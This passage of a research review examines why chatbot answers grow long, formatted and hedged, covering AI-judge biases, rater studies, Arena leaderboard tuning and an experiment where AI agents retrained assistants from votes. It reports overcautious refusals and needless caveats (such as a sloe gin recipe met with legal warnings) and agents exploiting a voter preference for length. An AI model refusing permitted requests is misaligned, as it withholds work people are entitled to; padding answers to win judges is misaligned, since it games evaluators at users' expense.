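As a judge, Claude Sonnet 4 strongly favoured markdown but slightly penalised padding, so a judge can favour one element of the style without favouring the rest. Results also depend heavily on which model is the judge. GPT-4o was close to neutral on both, while the older GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text in about 90% of the pairs that Zhang and colleagues prepared.

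It is less clear how far AI judges differ from people. Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the markdown pairs, and they chose markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. With 60 human judgments, the margin of error is at least 12 points either way, so people clearly differed from the judges that chose markdown most often, but perhaps not from those that chose it least often. The crowdworkers in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* apparently chose structured answers far more often than Soumik's two annotators did.

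In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026), three AI judges compared a plain answer with the same answer with a bullet mark in front. According to the paper, the measured preference depends on how long the text is, so a figure from one-line answers may not apply to full-length ones.

Even a slight preference in an AI judge can have a large effect on training, because the judge may make the same choice nearly every time. Suppose Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled a set of preference data and never called a tie. Its score of 0.76 means that markdown would win 88% of the pairs, and a reward model trained on them would learn a score gap of about 2 in markdown's favour. Labels from Soumik's two annotators, which favoured markdown in 57% of pairs, would produce a gap of only 0.28. At beta = 1, a model that started by formatting half its answers would end up formatting 88% of them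 with the judge's labels and 57% with the human ones. The gap is smaller with human labels because human raters disagree with one another, while a single judge can lean the same way every time.

Instructions to the judge can weaken the preference. When Soumik required a step-by-step analysis before the verdict, the markdown score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.

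AI judges probably did not start the style, since they are language models that learned from human writing, human votes or older assistants. But they can pass it on to new models and strengthen it, even after human raters stop preferring it.

### Five kinds of hedging

People use the word "hedging" for several habits that may have different causes. The examples below are made-up replies to someone who asks whether cooked rice will keep overnight.

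| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Expressed uncertainty | "I think it keeps for a day, but I'm not certain." |
| Safety caveat | "Spoiled rice can make you ill, so see a doctor if you feel unwell." |
| Refusal or disclaimer | "As an AI, I can't advise you on food safety." |
| Balanced list of views | "Some cooks throw leftovers away, while others keep them for days." |
| Cautious closing summary | "In summary, it generally depends on how you store it." |

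Expressed uncertainty is the most useful of these when it is calibrated, meaning that the doubt matches the chance of being wrong. Answers given with 70% confidence, for example, should be right about 70% of the time. The other kinds can appear even when the model has no reason to doubt the facts.

### How people respond to expressed uncertainty

Raters slightly disfavour answers that express doubt. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four preference datasets for phrases such as "I'm not sure" and found them in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. Phrases that expressed certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers, so raters seem to have preferred plain statements to ones that expressed either doubt or certainty. One of the four datasets was synthetic, so the figures do not come only from human raters.

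A reward model trained on these datasets showed a much stronger preference when Zhou and colleagues had it score replies to questions about capital cities. Plain statements averaged 4.03, confident phrases 0.82 and uncertain ones −1.86. If these scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale, the gap between plain and uncertain replies implies that a rater would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time, a far stronger preference than any in the preference data. The replies were only openings such as "I think it's", without the name of a city, so the scores for full answers could be closer together. Even so, the result resembles the exaggerated preference for length in other reward models, except that this preference discourages hedging, which is part of the chatbot style.

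Training seems to have made models sound more certain. Zhou and colleagues asked models from different stages of training for answers along with their level of certainty. Early GPT-3 models without RLHF expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the RLHF version expressed certainty more often. The base and finished versions of Llama 2 differed in the same way.

The finished assistants in this study expressed too little doubt. When nine of them answered multiple-choice questions without being asked about certainty, only 5% of the answers included any phrase about confidence. When prompted to include such phrases, the models expressed certainty more often than doubt, and 47% of their confident answers were wrong.

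Raters have a practical reason to mark down an uncertain answer: it leaves the user with more work, even if the doubt is justified. In one of the study's experiments, 25 people saw the openings of an AI's answers to questions about obscure capitals and decided whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer later. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time when the opening was plain or confident, and chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time when it expressed doubt.

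### Assertive answers and missed errors

A confident tone can also hide mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), five models wrote summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told them to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. One group of crowdworkers rated overall quality, another marked errors and a third rated how assertive the texts were. The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate how many errors the crowdworkers had missed.

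The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive texts than in cautious ones. They marked more factual errors in the cautious texts than in texts written without instructions about tone, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. This comparison excluded refusals, so the crowdworkers were not simply reacting to answers that failed to help.

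Assertiveness and rated quality had a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that a confident tone could raise ratings, or good answers could sound confident. The missed errors are better evidence that tone affects judgment, because the researchers changed the tone on purpose. A rater trying to reward accuracy may therefore still reward confidence.

### How people respond to caveats and refusals

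PRISM participants' ratings barely varied with the number of caution phrases in an answer. In the reanalysis by Chen and colleagues, answers with one standard deviation more caution phrases scored only 0.05 points higher on a 100-point scale, and the margin of error easily included zero. Participants rated the importance of safety at 80.5 out of 100 on average, but answers with more caution phrases did not seem safer to them.

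Phrases that introduced different viewpoints had a similarly weak effect. Answers with more of them seemed slightly better at covering those viewpoints, but the phrases were not associated with the ratings when participants later compared two answers from the same model.

Raters clearly score refusals lower. Chen and colleagues found that the penalty was 1.18 points smaller on controversial topics, where people may expect some reluctance. In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues found that refusing a reasonable request lowered a text's overall rating more than any of the nine other errors they tracked, and much more than factual mistakes did.

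These results make raters' taste a poor explanation for hedging, because ordinary votes would not have pushed a model towards it. Raters penalise refusals, slightly disfavour doubt and barely react to caveats. The Arena votes analysed in *Feedback Forensics* also leaned slightly against uncertain or evasive answers.

### Why models hedge anyway

InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions, and OpenAI's researchers suspected that this came partly from their own instructions to contractors. When they asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was "no way to accurately predict what will happen" and listed factors such as the size of the cannonball. The researchers thought the pumpkin would probably explode. Their instructions had told contractors to reward "epistemic humility", meaning openness about the limits of one's knowledge.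 Contractors may then have favoured hedged answers, and the reward model would have learned to do the same.

The team did not test this suspicion or count how often the model hedged. Still, rankings are not always evidence of taste, because a contractor who ranks a cautious answer first may be following instructions. The guidelines for the final evaluation also warned against misplaced doubt. If a user asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model was supposed to correct the false premise, not reply that this was unclear.

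The InstructGPT examples may be compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding that RLHF makes models express less doubt, because "I'm not sure" is about the model's knowledge, while "it depends on many factors" is about the subject. Training could discourage the first kind of phrase without affecting the second, or even encourage the second if raters see it as thorough. The studies described here did not compare the two, so this is a guess.

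Safety training is a plausible source of caveats and refusals. Hosking and colleagues give the example of a request for a sloe gin recipe. Llama 2 13B Chat warned that making the drink might be illegal and that some recipes contained toxic ingredients, and suggested buying a legal alternative. When told to be assertive, it began to give the recipe but still recommended talking to a medical professional before drinking any alcohol. Cohere's Command 52B simply gave a recipe. One request to two models that differ in many ways can't show which part of Llama 2's training produced the warnings. But the warnings look like a safety rule applied too widely, a risk that OpenAI's researchers mention in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* when they discuss teaching models to refuse.

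Caution and refusal may also be hard to separate in training. When Hosking and colleagues told models to be cautious and uncertain, the share of refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, though they hadn't asked for refusals. A developer who rewards caution could therefore also get more refusals.

Once a model has learned to add caveats, it may keep adding them even if raters don't care about them. Under the amplification formula, preference training doesn't change how common a trait is if the trait has no reward gap and no link to any rewarded trait. If safety examples lead a model to put warnings in 40% of its answers, and the reward model scores answers the same with or without warnings, the figure will stay at about 40%. A later model trained on those answers will learn to add warnings too.

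Guidelines and safety training therefore explain hedging better than votes do, mainly because votes favor answers that hedge less. The evidence that guidelines or safety training caused hedging is one team's suspicion and a few examples. Training on another model's answers can explain how hedging spreads between models, but the earlier model must have learned it somewhere else.

### The cautious closing summary

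None of this evidence directly measures the cautious closing summary. The PRISM reanalysis does not include it as a feature, Zhou and colleagues looked at phrases about confidence, and Hosking and colleagues' list of errors has no entry for it. A summary can repeat the answer, add doubt or do both, and raters may like one and dislike the other.

At least one example of hedging is older than ChatGPT, so the habit did not begin with ChatGPT's public users. OpenAI's researchers asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating. The model offered several theories, then ended by noting that there was no hard scientific evidence for them and that "it is ultimately up to each individual to decide". The researchers had chosen the question to show a weakness, so the example doesn't show how common such endings were.

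Guidelines that rewarded humility could have produced this ending. The model could also have learned it from the essays and articles in its pretraining data, many of which end cautiously. Or, if long answers are more likely to end with a summary, summaries may have become more common as answers got longer, just as lists can become more common when a reward model rewards only detail.

Two fairly simple studies would help separate these possibilities. Researchers could count closing summaries in answers from the published versions of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 at each stage of training, to see when the summaries first appear and when they become more common. They could also delete the summary from real chatbot answers and ask people which version they prefer, reporting results separately for summaries that only repeat the answer and those that add doubt.

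## How developers train towards votes

Developers can train their next models on public votes, or use the votes to choose between candidate versions of a model. They have a reason to do both because they can advertise a high rank.

Much of the data reaches developers through the voting site. When a model runs on its developer's servers, Chatbot Arena sends visitors' prompts there, and the developer can keep them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a developer whose model runs elsewhere can ask for 20% of the records involving that model, including the votes. Arena has also published sets of votes that anyone can use. Prompts are useful even without votes, because a developer can have its own raters or a reward model judge answers to them.

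Companies can also use votes to decide which version of a model to release. A team often has several candidates that do about equally well on benchmarks but answer differently. Arena lets developers test unreleased versions anonymously, and in 2025 LMArena reported that it had run more than 300 such tests. In July 2026 the site added rankings made by reward models built from millions of votes, according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026). Such a reward model could score a candidate without new votes, but it may also reproduce the earlier voters' style preferences.

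### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it publicized an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which ranked second behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, the software developer Simon Willison at first mistook this for the released model's rank and later added a correction.

Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the released version of Llama 4 lacked the "expressive, emoji-filled responses" that users had seen on the leaderboard. Surge AI, a data-labelling company critical of Arena, gives an example in which someone asked the experimental version "what time is it?" and it replied with several bulleted options, bold text and emojis. These are impressions and a single example rather than counts, though they describe much of the chatbot style.

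The experimental version of Meta's Maverick fell from second place to fifth with style control on, the news site The Decoder reported. LMArena then added the released version, which ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all months old, according to All Global News' *Meta's Maverick AI Model Performance*. The released version seems to have ranked well below fifth, so length and formatting probably explain only part of the experimental version's advantage. Tone may explain some of the rest, since the experimental version also lost places when LMArena controlled for sentiment and emojis.

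LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and said it would update its policies. Meta had labelled the entry experimental, and LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat.

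In an interview that Willison quotes, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top", and that the released version had "no tuning for that at all".

The case is good evidence that a developer seeking votes may produce more of the style. Meta made two versions of the same model, and the one it tuned for voters used more emojis and, in at least one answer, heavy formatting. But the statements don't explain how Meta tuned that version. The company could have trained on votes, tried many candidates or written new example answers. Meta released the other version to the public, so a style that wins votes does not always reach ordinary users. Zuckerberg's explanation was that public benchmarks often reflect narrow uses that differ from what most people do with Meta's products.

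### Choosing between private versions

Singh and colleagues found 27 unreleased Meta models on Arena in the period before the Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. They identified each model's developer by asking the model, so the counts are approximate. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena.

The main complaint in *The Leaderboard Illusion* is that a developer can test many versions and publish only the best score. Every score contains some luck, so the highest of several tends to be too high. The paper gives inconsistent results for its own simulation of this advantage, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary choice of how widely the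 scores vary. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects even this to disappear as new votes arrive.

Real differences between versions of a model affect chatbot style more than luck does, because a version that people prefer for its layout will keep its lead as new votes come in, while a lucky score will fade. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of Cohere's Aya Vision 32B, each slightly better on different benchmarks. The versions scored 1,059 and 1,097. The margins of error overlap, so the true gap could be much smaller, but a developer who wanted a high rank would still choose the second version.

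The developer would make the same choice if the second version had won only because its answers were longer. In Arena's 2024 votes, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with an advantage of about 43 points, slightly more than the gap between the two Aya Vision versions. A company can therefore move towards longer answers without training on any votes, and the change could become large if it chooses this way at every release.

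LMArena defends pre-release testing by arguing that a good benchmark should help developers find their best models. It says that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. It also planned to mark a new model's score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, until 2,000 fresh votes came in. The fresh votes would correct scores inflated by luck, but not scores raised by voters' real preference for style. Style control does more to weaken the incentive to train for style, at least for companies that want a high place in Arena's default ranking.

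### Training on Arena data

Developers also differ in how much Arena data they receive. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI got 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%. LMArena disputed the 8.9% figure and put open models' share at 40.9%, but it counted both groups as open. Singh and colleagues' estimates for the two groups add up to 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

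Recent data is useful because visitors repeat prompts. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

To find out how much Arena data could help, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a Cohere base model three times with the same amount of training, changing only the share of examples that came from Arena battles. GPT-4o then compared each model's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, the benchmark Feuer and colleagues studied. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

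| Share of Arena data | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on Arena-Hard more than doubled, while the MMLU score did not improve. LMArena points out that Arena-Hard uses an AI judge instead of human votes, so the result does not show that the model would have gained as much on Arena.

The judge also makes it hard to tell what the trained models learned. In Feuer and colleagues' experiments, an AI judge on this benchmark penalised compressed answers far more than answers with a factual mistake. The trained models may have won by writing longer, more formatted answers, which would not help on a multiple-choice test. They may also have become better at the kinds of questions Arena visitors ask, which MMLU does not test. Measuring the length and formatting of the three models' answers would help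 to separate these possibilities.

### Ten AI agents and their first votes

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked models before and after their developers received votes, although the developers were themselves AI systems. They were ten leading models working as agents, running commands and carrying out a long task on their own. Each agent had six days, 1,000 hours of GPU time and $300 of credit to turn the same NVIDIA base model into an assistant, and it chose the data and wrote the training code itself. The agents were told in their instructions that people would evaluate the result, but nothing about length or formatting.

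Visitors then compared the ten assistants in blind battles, online and at the Conference on Language Modeling in San Francisco. The battles also included NVIDIA's finished assistant, built from the same base model, as a reference. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes in this first stage. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

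These are raw win rates, and the better assistants also tended to write longer answers. Huang and colleagues therefore applied style control with Arena's four features. The table gives their coefficients for both stages, with 95% intervals in brackets, next to Arena's 2024 coefficients.

| Feature | First stage | Second stage | Arena, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.17 (−0.04 to 0.37) | 0.39 (0.24 to 0.56) | 0.25 |
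| Lists | 0.29 (0.12 to 0.49) | 0.22 (0.07 to 0.37) | 0.03 |
| Headers | −0.01 (−0.19 to 0.17) | 0.12 (−0.02 to 0.25) | 0.02 |
| Bold | 0.22 (0.03 to 0.45) | −0.01 (−0.16 to 0.16) | 0.02 |

In both stages, lists had a much larger coefficient than on Arena. The other estimates are less stable. The first stage had only 795 usable votes and the second 1,096, and the features overlap as they do on Arena.

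### What the agents did with the votes

In the second stage, each agent received the records of 213 to 276 battles that its own assistant had played. Each record included both answers and the vote. The agent then had three more days to improve the assistant. Nobody told the agents what patterns the votes contained.

Huang and colleagues then held a second round of voting to compare each assistant with the unchanged NVIDIA reference. The gaps below are differences in style-controlled rating, and a negative gap means the assistant rated lower than the reference. "Imitation" means the agent used the answers people preferred for supervised fine-tuning. "Pairs" means it used both preferred and rejected answers for preference training.

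| Agent | Median answer in tokens | Gap to the reference | Use of the battles |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61 → 508 | −207 → −35 | Imitation |
| Step 5 Preview | 326 → 322 | −160 → −62 | Imitation |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 342 → 460 | −92 → −24 | Not used in training |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 269 → 375 | −156 → −96 | Imitation |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 358 → 382 | −113 → −68 | Pairs |
| Grok 4.7 | 454 → 401 | −56 → −46 | Pairs |
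| GLM-5.3 | 523 → 414 | −70 → −61 | Imitation |
| GPT-6 Astra | 519 → 305 | +1 → +7 | Wrote corrected answers |
| Kimi K3 | 394 → 468 | −112 → −125 | Pairs |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 335 → 322 | −69 → −83 | Pairs |

Eight of the ten assistants improved relative to the reference. Part of this shared gain could come from an error in the reference's first rating, which had a margin of about 100 points either way. If that rating was too high by chance, all ten assistants would seem to improve later. The differences between assistants are more reliable, and the DeepSeek-trained assistant gained 172 points, far more than the median of 28.

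Some agents deliberately sought longer answers. One concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and changed its assistant's instructions and training answers to produce longer replies. Another chose between candidates using a reward model that, by the agent's own measurement, predicted votes about as well as length did. Agents also responded to other problems in the battles, such as incomplete answers, needless refusals and repetition.

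After receiving votes, the assistants seem to have moved towards a common range of answer lengths rather than all writing longer answers. Five wrote more than in the first stage and five wrote less, including the three that had written the longest answers. Median lengths ranged from 61 to 523 tokens in the first stage and from 305 to 508 in the second. The questions differed between the two stages, which also affects length.

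Copying may help explain this. The battle records included the opponents' answers, so agents that imitated preferred answers could use those too. The DeepSeek agent repeated the winning answers 60 times in its training data. Its assistant had been the lowest rated, so many of those answers probably came from opponents that wrote much longer answers. GLM-5.3 also trained on both its own and its opponents' winning answers. Its summary describes the finished model's answers as the length its voters preferred. The model's median answer became about a fifth shorter.

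### When a longer answer is a better one

It was reasonable to make the DeepSeek-trained assistant's answers longer. A median of 61 tokens is only about 45 words, and 21% of its first-stage answers had fewer than 150 characters. Visitors most often asked for analysis or an explanation, which such short answers can hardly give. An agent that saw its assistant losing for this reason could have concluded either that people like long answers or that its answers were incomplete, and it would have made them longer in both cases.

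Both taste and real improvement seem to have contributed to the assistant's higher ratings. Its gap to the reference shrank by 305 points, from −386 to −81, without style control and by 172 points with it. More than half of the gain remained after adjusting for length and formatting, although that adjustment can't cleanly separate taste from quality.

Benchmarks offer limited evidence of a real improvement. Huang and colleagues measured each assistant's progress from the base model to the NVIDIA reference on 12 tests, and the DeepSeek-trained assistant's median progress rose by only 4 percentage points. Its score rose from 14.9% to 26.9% on a coding benchmark that runs the code to see whether it works and gives no credit for extra explanation. But the agent had also added new code data, so the votes may have contributed little to that gain. Across the ten assistants, changes in human ratings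 were unrelated to changes in benchmark progress.

The other assistants' results also show that an assistant could improve without writing longer answers. The Step-trained assistant gained 98 points with answers of almost the same length, while the Kimi-trained one wrote more and lost 13 points. The Astra-trained assistant cut the length of its median answer by about 40%, and its rating stayed close to the reference's. In a smaller round after the main voting, it lost to the DeepSeek-trained assistant by 18 battles to 10, even though its style-controlled rating was higher. That is too few battles to be sure which one people preferred, but a developer looking only at wins would have chosen the DeepSeek-trained assistant, which was wordier.

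The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the votes. Every agent also had extra time and computing power, and no comparison group received these without the votes. The MiniMax agent gained 68 points without training on its battles, although it could have learned from reading them. Each agent also ran only once.

RSI Arena nevertheless shows half of the loop that the third explanation describes. People voted, developers studied the votes, and some of the next models changed their answers to match. The other half would be voters changing their standards because of the answers they read, but Huang and colleagues did not track whether individual voters did this. The length coefficient rose from 0.17 to 0.39 between the two stages, but the intervals overlap, the questions and answers were different, and the stages were only days apart.

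## Whether using chatbots changes what people expect of an answer

The loop explanation requires that reading chatbot answers changes how people judge later ones. Taste or training could have produced the chatbot style without that change, so evidence about how readers' judgments change over time is relevant mainly to the loop explanation.

### Three ways expectations could change

Someone who has read thousands of chatbot answers may now reject answers they would once have accepted, whatever the layout. They may have come to expect headers and bullets, so that a plain paragraph looks unfinished. Or they may have tired of that style and now prefer plain paragraphs. Only a growing preference for headers and bullets would reinforce the feedback loop. Higher standards would push developers towards better answers, and fatigue with the formatting would push them away from it.

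These changes would leave different traces in the votes on a site such as Chatbot Arena.

| Change in readers | "Both are bad" votes on the same two models | Reward for length and formatting |
|---|---|---|
| A higher bar for any answer | Rise | Stays the same |
| A stronger taste for the style | May rise if both models write plainly | Rises |
| A reaction against the style | May rise if both models format heavily | Falls |

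Adaptation-level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson set out in a 1964 book, holds that people judge things against a reference formed by their past experience. A 15-degree day, for example, feels warmer after a cold winter than after a hot summer. If chatbots keep improving, the reference rises, and the same answer seems worse than it did before. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen and colleagues add that the reference comes from chatbots as a whole, so a better model from one company can make people less satisfied with another company's.

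The theory explains a higher bar more easily than a change of taste. Suppose a reader's satisfaction with an answer is its quality minus the reference. When two answers appear side by side, the reference cancels out:

(quality A − reference) − (quality B − reference) = quality A − quality B

The reader is less satisfied with both answers but prefers A as strongly as before. Votes move towards lists only if lists count for more in the reader's judgment of quality, and a higher reference point does not cause that.

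People could also judge an answer's length against the length they are used to. A 200-word answer would look thorough to someone used to 100 words and brief to someone used to 400. The second reader might then want longer answers or might stop noticing length, and the theory does not predict which.

### Harsher votes on unchanged models

Chen and colleagues tested whether voters came to expect more, using 1,260,967 blind Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only pairs of models that should not have changed, either because the company had published a dated, fixed version or because anyone could download the weights. "Both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period, and for the same pair of models their share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that were often compared in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

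| Comparison | Monthly rise in "both are bad" votes |
|---|---|
| Same pair of models | 1.71 points |
| Same pair, 2024 only | 1.91 points |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 points |
| Same voter on the same pair | 2.30 points |
| Easy, single-question prompts in English | 1.30 points |
| Voters' first recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 points |

Individual voters' standards rose over time, so a change in who votes can't fully explain the rise, although Arena identifies voters by internet address, so one "voter" may be several people. Newcomers also had higher standards than earlier newcomers. They may have formed those standards by using ChatGPT or another assistant, but Arena doesn't record what people use elsewhere.

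Harder questions could also make voters harsher. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts, the monthly rise was still about 1.6 points. The rise also persisted in the periods between redesigns of the voting page and among models whose answers stayed about the same length.

The data include one rough measure of exposure to chatbots, the number of votes a person had already cast. Within the same month, people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 percentage points more likely to reject both answers. Practice may have raised their standards, or people with higher standards may be more likely to keep voting. Voters did not become harsher in the battle after one with a strong model, which is consistent with expectations that change slowly.

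Voters' choices between the two models were much steadier. In 2024, voters who picked one of the answers chose the higher-rated model's 66.5% of the time, with no trend. Over about seven months, "both are bad" votes rose by roughly 14 points, while the rate at which voters chose the higher-rated model changed by less than 2 points.

### What the harsher votes leave open

None of this shows that voters came to expect longer answers or more lists. A voter who clicks "both are bad" doesn't have to give a reason. Both answers may have been wrong or too thin, or the voter may have been tired of padding. Chen and colleagues also can't tell whether voters demanded more or whether they read more closely and noticed more flaws.

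The steady choices between models don't rule out a change in taste either. The "stronger" model is the one with the higher rating, and it may use more or less formatting than its opponent. If it uses more lists in half of the pairs and fewer in the other half, a growing taste for lists would help it in some pairs and hurt it in others, and its average share would stay flat. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the average could hide such changes.

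If stronger models usually wrote longer answers, a growing preference for length should have raised their share of the votes, but perhaps too little to notice. If their answers were half a standard deviation longer on average, and the length coefficient rose from 0.25 to 0.35, their share would rise from 66.5% to only 67.6%, well within the margin of error. The preference for length could have grown by 40% without a detectable change in this result.

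Researchers could run a better test on the same votes by checking whether the longer answer's advantage grew over time on the same pairs of models. The public record includes the lengths of the answers but not their text, so researchers can't use it to count lists. Chen and colleagues used the lengths for other purposes, such as checking that the models had not changed.

### The same people two years later

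In September 2025, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited participants from the 2023 PRISM study to take part in a follow-up, *PRISM-X*, and 530 did. Between the two studies, the share who used language models daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used one fell from 19.4% to 2.1%.

In 2023, each participant wrote a few sentences about how an AI should behave. When shown their description again, 92.0% said it still reflected their preferences. This suggests that two years of heavier use changed little, but it is easy to agree with one's own words. Nearly half of the participants also edited their description. Kirk and colleagues call the edits small, though they averaged 121 characters, or about 20 words, in descriptions of two to five sentences. The only wish that became significantly more common was for personalised guidance, which rose from 42.2% to 49.8%.

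These descriptions are weak evidence about length in any case. People asked what they want from an AI tend to name broad qualities such as accuracy, and in the PRISM dataset those priorities did not predict how strongly a person rewarded long answers. Chen and colleagues, who reanalyzed the dataset, cite the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 argument that people often explain a judgment with a plausible theory of what should have influenced it. Someone who believes accuracy should matter most could say so in both 2023 and 2025, even if their response to long answers had changed.

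The choices people made in 2025 are more informative. Participants typed a prompt, saw answers from four unnamed models and picked a favourite. Each extra 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of being picked by 1.57. These participants had read far more chatbot text than people had in 2023 and still tended to pick longer answers, which suggests that people haven't turned strongly against length in general. But the models' first answers averaged only 262 to 355 characters, or roughly 45 to 60 words, so people who prefer the longer answers in this range may still find 400 words too many.

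Kirk and colleagues did not test whether the reward for length had grown since 2023, and the published figures don't allow a fair comparison. The original study's models were told to keep answers under 50 words, and the 2025 study used different models and asked for a single choice instead of separate ratings.

The researchers trained one of the 2025 models with DPO on the pooled 2023 ratings. Participants chose it in 28.5% of trials, compared with 22.0% for the model it started from, and much of its advantage was associated with its longer answers. Ratings from a time when few participants used chatbots daily were therefore still a useful guide to what the group liked two years later. This suggests that the group's taste was fairly stable, although the result would be the same if that taste had grown stronger.

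### Newcomers and heavy users

A direct test of whether using chatbots changes what people expect would show newcomers and heavy users the same answers in different lengths and layouts, but there seems to be no published study of this kind. The closest studies measure how much people have used chatbots but then examine something other than length and layout.

For example, Liu, Karimnazarov and White (2025, *Trapped by Expectations*) recruited 450 crowdworkers, of whom 28% had never used ChatGPT and 20% used it daily or almost daily. Prior use was associated with what participants expected ChatGPT to be able to do, such as finding a website or checking a fact. Frequent users also used fewer hedge words in their prompts. Participants rated whether each reply exceeded, met or fell short of their expectations. Comparing those ratings by reply length and prior use would come close to the missing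 test, but Liu and colleagues used them to study how people change their prompts.

*Beyond Average Gains* (2026), a study of AI for learning, asked participants to rate how complete a standard assistant's information was, a quality closer to length. Those whose earlier experiences with chatbots had been comfortable gave higher ratings than those whose experiences had been neutral. These groups differed in how they felt about chatbots, and people who like chatbots may rate everything about them more highly. How often people had used chatbots was associated with two other ratings, for adoption and learning management.

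*Mind the Style* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that experienced users judge chatbots more critically and value efficiency and clarity over friendliness, while novices may respond better to supportive language. If the same applies to length and formatting, heavy users might have less patience with padding but still welcome headings that help them find things quickly. The feedback loop between what chatbots produce and what people expect would then strengthen some conventions and weaken others.

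The original PRISM data would also allow a rough check of whether participants who had never used a language model in 2023 rewarded length as strongly as those who used one every day. But people choose how much to use chatbots, so any difference could have existed before they started.

### A month with a warm or cold chatbot

Random assignment avoids that problem. In an earlier project, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to different versions of a Llama model (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). Some versions were warm and tried to build a relationship with the user, while others were cold and formal. Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

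In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions had slowly fallen and ratings of the cold versions had risen at about the same rate. Adaptation-level theory predicts this pattern if both groups came to judge the chatbot against what they had grown used to.

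This result doesn't support the loop, since repeated exposure made warmth less appealing. It may not apply to layout, though. Warmth made conversations more enjoyable but not more helpful, and helpfulness ratings stayed stable throughout the month. If people like headings because they are useful, that preference could outlast the appeal of a friendly tone.

Participants also never chose between a warm answer and a cold one, so the standard they judged answers by could have changed without changing which they would pick if they saw both. Lower enjoyment also doesn't always mean lower demand, because participants in the warm group became sadder about ending their conversations even as they found them less engaging. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term ratings, which developers use in training, overestimate how much people will like a relationship-seeking chatbot in the long run.

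### Peer reviewers and elaborate prose

The best evidence that readers can stop rewarding a stylistic trait comes from peer review. *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (Zheng, 2026) measured how heavily each paper's abstract used long words and how this related to reviewers' scores. It covered 124,615 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, between 2018 and 2025.

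The papers also changed over those years, which alone might explain the weaker link between long words and scores. Zheng therefore used a comparison set of 81,850 AI-written reviews of ICLR papers from the same years. One family of models produced them all in early 2025 with a single prompt, so the standards were the same for every year. If the link weakened in the human reviews but not in the AI reviews, the papers were probably not the cause.

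The table shows how many standard deviations higher a paper scored if its abstract was at the 90th percentile for a trait rather than at the median.

| Trait | People, 2018–2020 | People, 2023–2025 | AI, 2018–2020 | AI, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long general words | 0.075 | 0.002 | 0.109 | 0.094 |
| Long technical terms | 0.071 | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| Varied sentence length | 0.045 | 0.052 | −0.020 | −0.001 |

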